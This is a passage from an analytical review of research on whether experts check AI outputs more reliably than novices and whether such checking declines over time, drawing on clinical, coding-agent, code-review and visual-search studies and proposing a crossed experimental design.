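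This suggests that at least some of the physicians knew enough to catch errors they would otherwise have accepted, and needed only a prompt to look harder, which would fit the attentional account of complacency. But physicians could also have scored higher without checking anything, by discarding the recommendation whenever the traffic light was red. They would then have been relying on three machines instead of one. Distinguishing these explanations would require seeing what physicians do when the light is wrong. The trial also does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light.

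Like the first trial, this one included no novices. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied novices in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, in which 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. So the students noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. Their results can't be compared directly with the physicians' because the cases, the chatbots and the frequency of errors all differed.

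### Telling right from wrong, or just rejecting more

Experts who accept fewer wrong AI answers than novices may just accept fewer AI answers of any kind. Researchers also need to know how often both groups accept right answers to tell whether experts have better judgment or are just warier in general.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed partly to study radar operators, separates the two. Suppose every AI answer gives the reader some feeling of doubt, and wrong answers tend to produce more doubt than right ones. The reader accepts an answer when the doubt is below some threshold. A better judge is someone for whom right and wrong answers feel more different. A warier judge is someone with a lower threshold. The usual measure of how different the two kinds of answer feel is

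*d′* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of zero. Here are a layperson and two pharmacists, with invented figures:

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
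|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 90% | 70% | 0.76 |
| Wary pharmacist | 74% | 45% | 0.76 |
| Discerning pharmacist | 90% | 45% | 1.41 |

If an experiment recorded only the wrong answers, the two pharmacists would look equally good. But the wary pharmacist is no better than the layperson at telling right answers from wrong ones, and just rejects more of both. In the earlier example, where nine of the 60 answers were wrong, the wary pharmacist would accept about two fewer wrong answers than the layperson and reject about eight more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is nearly four times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for warfarin. But if the chatbot improved until only one answer in 60 was wrong, an equally wary pharmacist would reject about 39 more right answers for every wrong one avoided.

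Radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study seem to have judged the advice better than the other physicians did, rather than trusted it less. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points more accurate. Together with the error rates above, this implies that radiologists were right in about 90% of the cases with right advice and the others in about 75%. The radiologists therefore made fewer mistakes whether the advice was right or wrong, which wariness alone would not produce. They also rated the quality of wrong advice a full point lower than that of right advice, compared with 0.4 points lower among the other physicians.

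Still, a radiologist who ignored the advice completely and read the X-rays well would produce much the same figures. To find out how people used the advice, one has to know what they thought before they saw it. Rainey and colleagues recorded this. Qualified radiographers and students gained similar amounts when the AI was right (14.7 and 13.0 points), but the radiographers lost less when it was wrong. They also changed their minds less often after seeing the AI's verdict (19.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for students), so they seem to have been more selective. With so few decisions, this is suggestive at best.

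Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found no such advantage. Twenty-two endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether there was a cancerous or precancerous growth. Four of them counted as experts. The published counts make it possible to pick out the decisions in which an endoscopist's unaided answer was at odds with the AI's, and to see how often the endoscopist came round to the AI's answer:

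| | Non-experts switched | Experts switched |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, endoscopist wrong | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| AI wrong, endoscopist right | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The experts switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so *d′* for their switching is close to zero (0.01). The non-experts' *d′* is 0.26, which is still poor. If anything, these experts used the AI's advice slightly worse than the non-experts did.

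This difference is weak evidence. If three of the 18 decisions in the last cell had been switches instead of five, the experts' *d′* would have been about 0.39, higher than the non-experts'. Only four of the 22 participants were experts, but they made 282 of the 1,034 decisions in the counts, more than they would have if everyone had judged the same number of videos, so the table is better as an illustration than as an estimate. The two groups were also similar in skill. The "non-experts" had practised for ten years on average and the experts for 15, and on these counts the non-experts were right 68% of the time without AI and the experts 71%. Groups this close in skill are unlikely to differ much in how well they use advice.

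As with the chatbot puzzles, people can accept an AI's error without being misled by it. When the AI was wrong, non-experts ended up with its wrong answer 63% of the time and experts 67% of the time. But in about four-fifths of those cases, in both groups, they had given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. The AI neither caused nor corrected these errors, though its agreement may have made people more confident in them.

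The evidence that experts reject too much good advice is stronger. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that national-security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment and treated its opinion as independent of theirs. Because both opinions were based on the same image, they were likely to share some mistakes, so the AI's agreement should have reassured the radiologists less than it did. An expert who gives an AI too little weight when it disagrees can therefore still be too reassured when it agrees.

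*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected its correct answers. Others may have asked it narrow questions and never seen the answer it would have given to the full case, which would be a problem with how they used the tool rather than a lack of trust in it.

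Roser and colleagues also found that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer when the AI was also correct, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. But experts made only five such decisions and non-experts six. Each time, the endoscopist's first answer had matched the AI's, so it is odd to treat the change as a rejection of its advice. The endoscopists had watched the video a second time, and people sometimes change their minds when they judge a difficult video again.

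The studies suggest that experts are both more discerning and warier, and that the balance depends on the task. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment knew a good deal that the other physicians did not, and the X-rays contained the evidence they needed to contradict the advice. The forecasters had no such evidence, and their confidence in their own judgment was mostly a handicap. A pharmacist is more like the radiologists when reading about ibuprofen and warfarin, and more like the forecasters when estimating next winter's demand for flu vaccines.

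### Who looks things up

When a radiologist rejects wrong advice, the final diagnosis doesn't show whether they examined the image more closely or saw at once that the advice was wrong. In Gaube and colleagues' hardest case, respondents may have mistaken overlapping ribs for a nodule, and adjusting the contrast and using the magnifying tool should have led them to the right diagnosis. A physician who got it wrong could have lacked the skill to interpret the enlarged image or could not have enlarged it at all, and the results also don't distinguish this lack of knowledge from a failure to check.

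Studies of chatbot users have better records of checking but weaker measures of expertise. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the browser extension showed that 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Participants were somewhat more likely to open such sites if they had little trust in chatbots or thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot.

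When the chatbot was wrong, each one-standard-deviation increase in self-rated familiarity with the topic went with about 36% lower odds of answering correctly. The same increase in chatbot literacy, which the researchers measured by asking how well people knew various AI terms and tools, went with about 50% higher odds. Familiarity was not significantly related to visiting outside sites, so people who felt more familiar with a topic seem to have agreed with the chatbot more readily without clearly checking less.

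This seems to contradict the protective view, but self-rated familiarity is a poor measure of expertise. Participants rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, and a confident paragraph about South American plants may have made the subject feel more familiar than it was. The questions were also obscure, and the researchers had chosen them because the available sources were misleading. Someone who half-remembers that Venezuela is rich in plant species will find the chatbot's wrong answer plausible, while a botanist would know that the correct answer is Colombia. The result therefore suggests a risk for people with a little knowledge, but it is almost no evidence about experts.

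The number of ordinary websites that people visited had no detectable relation to their accuracy, although those who consulted a second AI source did slightly better. People's checks were often poor, presumably because the websites contained the same misleading information that had led to the chatbot's errors. Domain expertise might matter more for judging sources than for deciding whether to check, since a botanist would know which of two conflicting websites to believe, but testing this would require a group of botanists.

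In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 postgraduates, researchers and industry professionals who had briefly tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. The system required users to approve its work at certain points before it would continue. Of the 63 participants, 22 (34.9%) still said they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. They were stating an intention after a short trial, and in practice people may be more careful when their name is on the paper or less careful when a deadline is close. Users can also approve the system's work without checking it.

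Almost none of this evidence concerns change over time. Rainey and colleagues' participants judged three examinations each, Qazi and colleagues' physicians diagnosed six cases, and Gaube and colleagues' diagnosed eight. Reading times in the aneurysm study were shorter with the software than without it, but this doesn't show whether they changed between the first scan and the last. The mammography study used 50 images, but its main result is an average. The most experienced radiologists were right on 45.5% of the images with wrong suggestions, which is consistent with their accuracy falling from 60% to 30% or with their starting badly and learning to be suspicious. Sánchez concludes that the existing studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

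## Does checking fall over time, and does it fall for experts?

Checking falls over time in some of the settings where researchers have tracked it, including among professionals. Nobody seems to know whether it falls more slowly for experts than for novices. There appears to be no published study that gives both groups the same AI outputs over weeks or months and compares how fast their checking falls, although a little-known one may exist.

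Studies of change over time measure the checks people make, the errors they catch, or how well they work without the AI, and any one of these can fall without the others falling.

### Self-reports over six months

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* sounds like the study this question needs. Its researchers surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months, during which the share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. At each wave they asked whether people felt able to check the correctness of solutions, including AI-generated ones:

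| Type of problem | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

These figures measure confidence, not checking. They are also weak evidence, because the waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were only partly the same people, and the researchers ran no significance tests. For difficult problems, the figure fell from roughly 18 of 21 people in the first wave to roughly 15 of 22 in the last. Most of that fall would have disappeared if three more people had said yes in the last wave.

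Respondents to the same survey became less sure of their checking in general, but surer of it on a particular problem. On the hardest of the four mathematical problems, which was about maximising profit under constraints, the share who said they could prove their solution correct rose from 66.7% to 80.0%, and the share who thought it was correct rose from 63.6% to 93.8%. Yet they got no better at the problem, and only about half of the submitted answers were right in any wave.

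The survey's closest measure of checking is a question about the order in which people tackle hard problems. Nobody in the first wave chose to ask ChatGPT first, then search the internet, then think. In the last wave, three people (13.0%) did. A more popular sequence (39.1%) put the internet search before ChatGPT, so the search could not have tested ChatGPT's answer, although people may have compared the two afterwards.

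*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* did not measure domain expertise, so it can't help to choose between the protective view and the complacency view. The researchers write that domain expertise "requires systematic investigation". They suggest that experts' mental models may protect them, and that novices may either lose more skill than experts or benefit more, since AI could narrow the gap between the two groups.

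### Checks recorded as people work

Records of behaviour are better evidence than recollections. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos over three rounds, and some participants had an AI assistant. As the rounds went on, more of those with the assistant asked it without watching the part of the video that contained the answer (15% more for short videos and 17% more for long ones).

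The AI was helpful in the first round and deceptive in the second. The share of people who asked it and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Some people were starting to check while others were giving up on the video. This fits the idea that noticing errors reminds people to check, though apparently only a minority responded that way. An average checking rate for the whole group would have hidden both changes.

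Timing people as they review AI suggestions would also show whether their checks become shallower. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers annotated their own sessions with the coding assistant Copilot. On average, they spent 22.4% of their session time thinking about and verifying its suggestions. This is a useful baseline, but a single average doesn't show whether that time was shrinking.

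### More approval and more interruption

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. When Anthropic collected data on it for a February 2026 report, the agent needed the user's approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

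Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. The first trend alone looks like verification decay, but Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of strategy. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse permission for a bad one, but once they switch approval off, they can stop a bad action only by interrupting. On this interpretation, experienced users still check, but they watch for problems instead of inspecting every step in advance.

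But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely, because it could come from their greater use of automatic approval. Suppose people interrupt 25% of automatically approved steps (an invented figure) and no others. If the share of steps approved automatically rises from 20% to 40%, interruptions rise from 5% to 10% of all steps. That is close to what Anthropic observed, even though nobody in this example becomes more or less watchful.

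How much protection users lost by switching approval off depends on how many errors they caught with it on. They may not have caught many, since Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that figure comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement promoting the alternative. A researcher could test this by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many of them users stop in time with approval on and with it off.

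More ordinary explanations could also account for the trend in approvals. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. If they approved more freely than others from the start, the curve would rise even if no individual changed.

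The evidence above concerns experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines domain expertise, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task. One instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. An expert who wanted to check everything would have about five times as much to read after each instruction as a novice would.

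Experts seemed to cope better when things went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those rated expert still ended in a success confirmed by the transcript, compared with 4% of those rated novice. Using this gap as evidence that experts were better at checking would be partly circular, because Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. A specialist who accepted everything without comment might have counted as a novice. Anthropic also doesn't report how either group's checking changed as people used the tool more.

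### Experts with twice as much to check

A checking rate can fall because there is more to check, even if nobody becomes more trusting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

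By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total volume had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. Combining the paper's figures gives a rough picture of what happened to them:

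| For every 100 pull requests before the increase | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number they approved without comment doubled. A reviewer could correctly claim to be doing as much careful reviewing as before, even though the share of code receiving it had fallen by about half. Similarly, if a pharmacist kept checking ten of a chatbot's answers a day while its daily output grew from 20 answers to 40, the share checked would fall from 50% to 25% without any change in the pharmacist's habits.

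Reviewers may approve code without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so comments may have fallen partly because the code improved. But He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review after the target was set, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. This suggests that reviewers had not come to trust AI code in particular. Overload and company policy are better explanations. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, compared with about 19% before.

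The company's quality measures changed little. Developers completed most pull requests (85%, down from 91%), and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Someone who thinks checking less is reasonable might conclude that the missing reviews weren't worth doing.

A high completion rate is weak evidence of quality when the reviewers who decide what to complete have become more lenient. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole or code that is hard to maintain may go unnoticed for years. The figures are therefore also a poor guide to how many errors experts missed. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

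The developers were professionals, so the study shows that the share of work experts check closely can fall by almost half within about a year. It does not show whether greater expertise slows the fall, because He and colleagues break down output gains by seniority but not reviewing. The most senior engineers might have kept writing comments while their juniors stopped, or the reverse.

Code reviews in other organisations suggest that the decline is concentrated among certain people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use were reviewed by someone other than the author, and that figure held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers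 weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for it.

For the category of people who ran fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% before agents were in use to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less than most. In repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so about half of the apparent decline came from a change in which repositories were in the data. Any study that compares this year's users with last year's can have the same problem, and a comparison of expert and novice trends would be especially vulnerable if novices were more likely to drop out.

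### Missing errors because they are rare

People can miss a larger share of errors even if they check just as often. They are more likely to overlook what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

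Professionals show the effect too. Karla Evans, Wolfe and their colleagues found it in cytologists, who examine cell samples for signs of cervical cancer. They then added a set of mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a test where half the cases had cancer, they missed about 12%. Wolfe and other colleagues found a similar pattern in airport baggage screeners, although they had only recently finished training.

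People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one, not because they become less able to see them. In signal detection terms, their threshold rises while their sensitivity (*d′*) stays much the same. This weakens the case that expertise is protective. Expertise raises *d′*, so experts should miss fewer rare targets than novices, but a high *d′* does not stop the threshold from rising. As with the pilots in the complacency experiments, finding the effect in professionals does not show whether it is smaller in them than in novices.

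The effect probably applies to some AI errors more than others. Looking for one wrong line in a long AI-written program or report is much like looking for a tumour in a mammogram, because the reader has to decide when to stop searching, and someone who expects to find nothing will stop sooner. With a single claim, the rarity of errors is more likely to affect whether the pharmacist looks it up at all. Once the pharmacist opens the database entry for ibuprofen and warfarin, the warning is easy to see, however rare such errors are.

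The rarity of errors also matters. A chatbot that is wrong in 15% of its answers is closer to the middle of Wolfe's range than to the bottom, so the effect of rarity should be modest. It should grow as AI improves, which adds to Rowe's worry that the remaining errors are the hardest to spot. But the total number of missed errors can fall. If the 2005 miss rates applied to AI answers, a reader of 1,000 answers would miss 16 errors when 10% of the answers were wrong, and three when 1% were.

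These experiments compare different target rates and don't follow a decline over months. People have to learn how rare a target is, so they would probably miss more errors as they learn, then level off. A study would then find a decline only if it started before people had finished learning. This might also help explain why Molloy and Parasuraman's participants were more likely to miss a failure that came late in the session.

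### Whether expertise itself lasts

The view that expertise protects against over-reliance assumes that experts keep their skills. If using AI weakens those skills, experts' checks will catch fewer errors and take more effort, which would also give them less reason to check.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a flexible camera. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes the results. Each doctor had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but it was available only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three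 months afterwards.

That is a drop of about a fifth within months among highly experienced doctors. But the study compares two periods, and more than the doctors' skill may have changed between them. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from those examined with it. Randomly assigning some clinics to receive the system later would have addressed most of these problems. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, says more studies are needed to confirm the result.

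Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months would be a surprisingly short time in which to forget what an adenoma looks like after 2,000 procedures. The study suggests that continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor who is used to waiting for the system to flag something may search less actively when it is off. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and it should wear off if the doctor worked without AI for a while. Testing the same doctors again after a month without the system would help to distinguish complacency from lost skill.

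Doctors who can still recognise an adenoma but have stopped looking for one will tend to miss those that the AI fails to flag, which is an omission error. They may still reject false flags as well as they ever did. Doctors who have lost the skill will do worse both at finding unflagged adenomas and at rejecting false flags.

Skill seems to fade when people go long enough without practice. In a 2018 study that Scientific American also describes, accountants had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An experiment that lasts 60 answers, or even six months, could miss this loss.

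A shorter MIT Media Lab study, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were genuine. According to Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, participants were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news with a chatbot's help. By the fourth week, their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study began. About a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined. The researchers classed a fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance.

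We can't be sure that the chatbot caused the decline unless we compare these people with others who judged the same news for four weeks without it, and Conner-Simons mentions no such group. People might have done worse in the fourth week because they were bored or because the new items happened to be harder, a real possibility with a pool of only about 50 items. Anku Rani, one of the researchers, names the small pool and the focus on the United States and the United Kingdom as limitations.

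The effect also seems to depend on how the AI helps. Participants were later better at detecting fake news on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions than if it had told them the answer, although the questions made it slower to use. As with the colonoscopy study, the results don't show whether experts lose less skill than novices. Experts have more skill to lose, but their longer practice may protect it.

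AI can also stop people from becoming experts. Scientific American describes a randomised trial by researchers at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Most of today's senior engineers, pharmacists and radiologists learned their jobs before they had such tools, so evidence that they catch AI errors well may not apply to people who reach the same seniority after learning with AI.

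## How to compare experts and novices on matched tasks

Experts and novices face different tasks even when they are given the same AI answers. This complicates any study that records what both groups check over several weeks to find out whether experts' checking declines more slowly. Suppose pharmacists and laypeople read the same 120 chatbot answers about drug interactions, with errors in the same places. The laypeople find the questions harder, take longer to look anything up and are less likely to find an error when they do. They probably also start with a different amount of trust in the chatbot. Any of these differences could make them check less, or give up sooner, even if a run of right answers weakened everyone's vigilance equally.

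The invented expert and novice both followed the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, but one made 40 checks before stopping and the other made two, only because their checks differed in effort and in the chance of finding an error. That is an extreme case, but real people also do less of a check when it takes more work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students check an automated aid's diagnoses of faults in a simulated space capsule. The students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to test a diagnosis, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. If novices need more steps than experts to check the same answer, they may skip more of them without being any less conscientious.

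Whether a researcher should remove these differences depends on the question. A hospital deciding who should review AI output needs to know the whole effect of expertise, including that experts find checking easier, so it should keep the differences. A psychologist studying whether subject knowledge changes how people react to a run of right answers has to make the checks as similar as possible for both groups. People who disagree about whether experts' checking declines more slowly may only be making different comparisons.

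### What a researcher can equate

Five conditions are fairly easy to make the same for both groups, but each leaves a difference behind:

| Condition | How to equate it | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | Write the answers in advance and give everyone the same ones | Experts notice more of the errors, so the AI seems less reliable to them |
| Exposure | Give everyone the same number of answers on the same days | Some people have used chatbots for years |
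| Stakes | Pay everyone the same for each correct decision | A professional may be more embarrassed by a mistake in their own field |
| Time | Set the same limit for each answer | The limit is tighter for people who read the material slowly |
| Access to sources | Provide the same database | Experts know where to look in it |

A researcher can reduce some of the remaining differences, but doing so creates other problems. Telling everyone after each answer whether it was right would show both groups the same error rate, but people seldom get such feedback at work, and it removes one reason to check. Giving novices easier questions would make the difficulty more equal, but the groups would then read different answers, and people may see less need to check a chatbot on an easy question.

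Another option is to train the novices. In *Misuse of automation*, a conference report on the second of Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe about four hours of practice followed by a 45-minute test the next day. Only people who passed took part, so participants who skipped a check could probably have carried it out. But training novices until they can check as easily and as well as experts makes them experts at that task, which leaves no novices for the comparison. Experts and novices can't be fully matched on how difficult the task is for them, how much time and effort a check takes, or how likely it is to succeed, because these differences are a large part of expertise.

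Temporary differences between the groups, such as lack of sleep, also matter, and not always in the expected direction. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, found that sleep-deprived participants were more careful with an automated aid. Pharmacists tested after a night shift might therefore look more vigilant than well-rested laypeople for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

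### Tax lawyers and pharmacists

A crossed design deals with many of these problems by testing each person both as an expert and as a novice. Suppose a researcher recruits 60 tax lawyers and 60 pharmacists for six weeks. Each week, everyone reads 20 AI answers about tax in one session and 20 about drug interactions in another. Half of each profession does the tax session first, and the other half does the drug session first. Everyone has the same tax handbook and interaction database, and earns the same amount for each correct decision to accept or reject an answer. The researcher records what people look up and calculates how fast each group's checking falls in each field.

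Here are some invented results, in percentage points per week:

| | Tax answers | Drug answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lawyers | −2 | −8 |
| Pharmacists | −8 | −6 |

The average slope is −4 in people's own field and −8 in the other field, so expertise slows the decline by 4 points a week. The same figure comes from averaging each profession's difference between its own field and the other:

effect of expertise = ½ × [(−2 − (−8)) + (−6 − (−8))] = ½ × (6 + 2) = 4

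A study that used only the drug answers would have found that pharmacists' checking fell just 2 points a week more slowly than lawyers'. A study that used only the tax answers would have found that lawyers' checking fell 6 points a week more slowly than pharmacists'. Both results would have been misleading, because the lawyers' checking in this example falls an average of 2 points a week more slowly than the pharmacists' across both fields. This difference makes expertise look weaker when the experts are pharmacists and stronger when they are lawyers. It cancels out in the crossed design because the lawyers contribute equally to the own-field and other-field averages.

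The design removes the effect of anything people bring to both fields, such as diligence, intelligence, age or general experience with chatbots. It also removes the effect of anything about a field that affects both professions equally, such as a badly organised handbook. Singh and colleagues compared pilots with non-pilots but had no second task at which the non-pilots were the experts, so they could not separate flying experience from other differences between the groups.

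Comparing the same people in their own field and in another measures the combined effect of everything that changes between the two, not just subject knowledge. Lawyers can check answers about tax more easily than answers about medicine, but they may also have more confidence, more interest in the answers and more professional pride. Their trust in AI may also differ. A lawyer who has read about invented citations may distrust AI on law and still believe it about medicine.

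Past use of AI is the hardest factor to separate from expertise. If a pharmacist's checking of AI answers about drugs had already declined before the study, their checking rate would stay low on drug questions but start higher and fall on tax questions. The steady rate on drug questions could then be mistaken for protection by expertise. Recruiting people who don't use AI in their own work would help, although they are becoming harder to find and may be unusually wary of AI. Otherwise, researchers can look at the starting rates, since a rate that stays at 90% is better evidence of protection than one that stays at 30%, which may have fallen before the study.

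To measure how much of expertise's effect comes from checking being easier for experts, the researcher could give a random half of the questions a button that opens the relevant passage of the handbook or database, rewritten in plain language. If expertise slows the decline in checking much less on those questions, ease of checking probably explains a good part of its effect on the others. If expertise slows the decline just as much, something else is responsible, perhaps recognition or pride.

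What people learn about the AI in one field may also affect how much they trust it in the other. After 20 right answers about tax, for example, they may trust the same AI more on questions about drugs. Presenting two assistants with different names and designs would reduce this carryover, but probably not eliminate it. The remaining carryover would make each person's two slopes more alike, so it would tend to hide an effect of expertise rather than create one.

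The novices in this design are also professionals. A pharmacist reading about tax knows little of the law but is used to reading technical documents and looking things up. The design therefore shows what expertise adds for people who already have these habits, and the difference between pharmacists and the general public could well be larger.

A crossed design makes better use of experts, who are hard to recruit, because all 120 people serve as both experts and novices. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) studied 68 novice physicians and 12 experienced ones as they diagnosed cases with an AI that was sometimes wrong. The imbalance matters little for that study's aim, which was to describe the physicians' patterns of reasoning. But comparing the two groups' averages would give only about as much precision as comparing two groups of 20.

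### Recording what people look up

Whether someone accepts a wrong answer depends on their knowledge and luck as well as on whether they checked it. To measure checking separately, researchers need to record what people look at before deciding. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed how to do this in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, using an earlier version of the task that Manzey and colleagues later used.

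The participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When a part such as a valve broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, and the participant had to decide whether to accept it. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs needed to test the diagnosis were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each stayed visible for only ten seconds. The click log therefore recorded everything a participant looked up.

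The researchers also worked out which readings a full check of each diagnosis required, and scored participants by the share of these they opened. Someone who opened two of four necessary readings scored 50%, however many unnecessary ones they opened. The 21% of participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had generally checked less thoroughly.

This method partly answers Moray's objection that we can't call monitoring complacent unless we know how much monitoring is best. But the score measures only how complete a check was, not whether a complete check was worth the effort.

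Manzey and colleagues then found that whether checking declines can depend on which readings are counted. In their first experiment, 42 students used an aid that was right about 18 faults in a row, over three 40-minute blocks. The researchers distinguished "necessary" readings from the larger set of "relevant" ones, which were useful but not all essential. The share of relevant readings that students opened fell significantly over the three blocks, as they learned which ones they could do without, but the share of necessary readings they opened stayed at about 93.5%.

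A researcher who counted every relevant lookup, rather than only the necessary ones, would have reported verification decay. Comparisons of experts and novices are especially vulnerable to this problem. Experts may know from the start which database entry matters, while novices open everything and gradually learn what to skip. The total number of lookups would then fall for novices and stay level for experts, even if both groups fully checked every answer throughout.

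The space capsule task also had the advantage that nobody could remember the current level of an oxygen tank, so people had to look it up to check it. Most AI answers lack this advantage. A pharmacist, for example, can check a claim about warfarin from memory without clicking on anything. The researcher could avoid this problem by asking about invented patients and clients, whose records everyone has to open, but experts who can't use their memory lose much of their advantage over novices. Another option is to have people think aloud, as the physicians in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* did. This can reveal when they compare an answer with memory, but having to explain themselves may also make them check more carefully than usual. Asking only a small random part of the sample to think aloud would show whether it changes what people look up.

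### Looking without seeing

A log of clicks can also overstate how much people check. At the end of the third block with the aid, Manzey and colleagues' students faced a seventh fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong.

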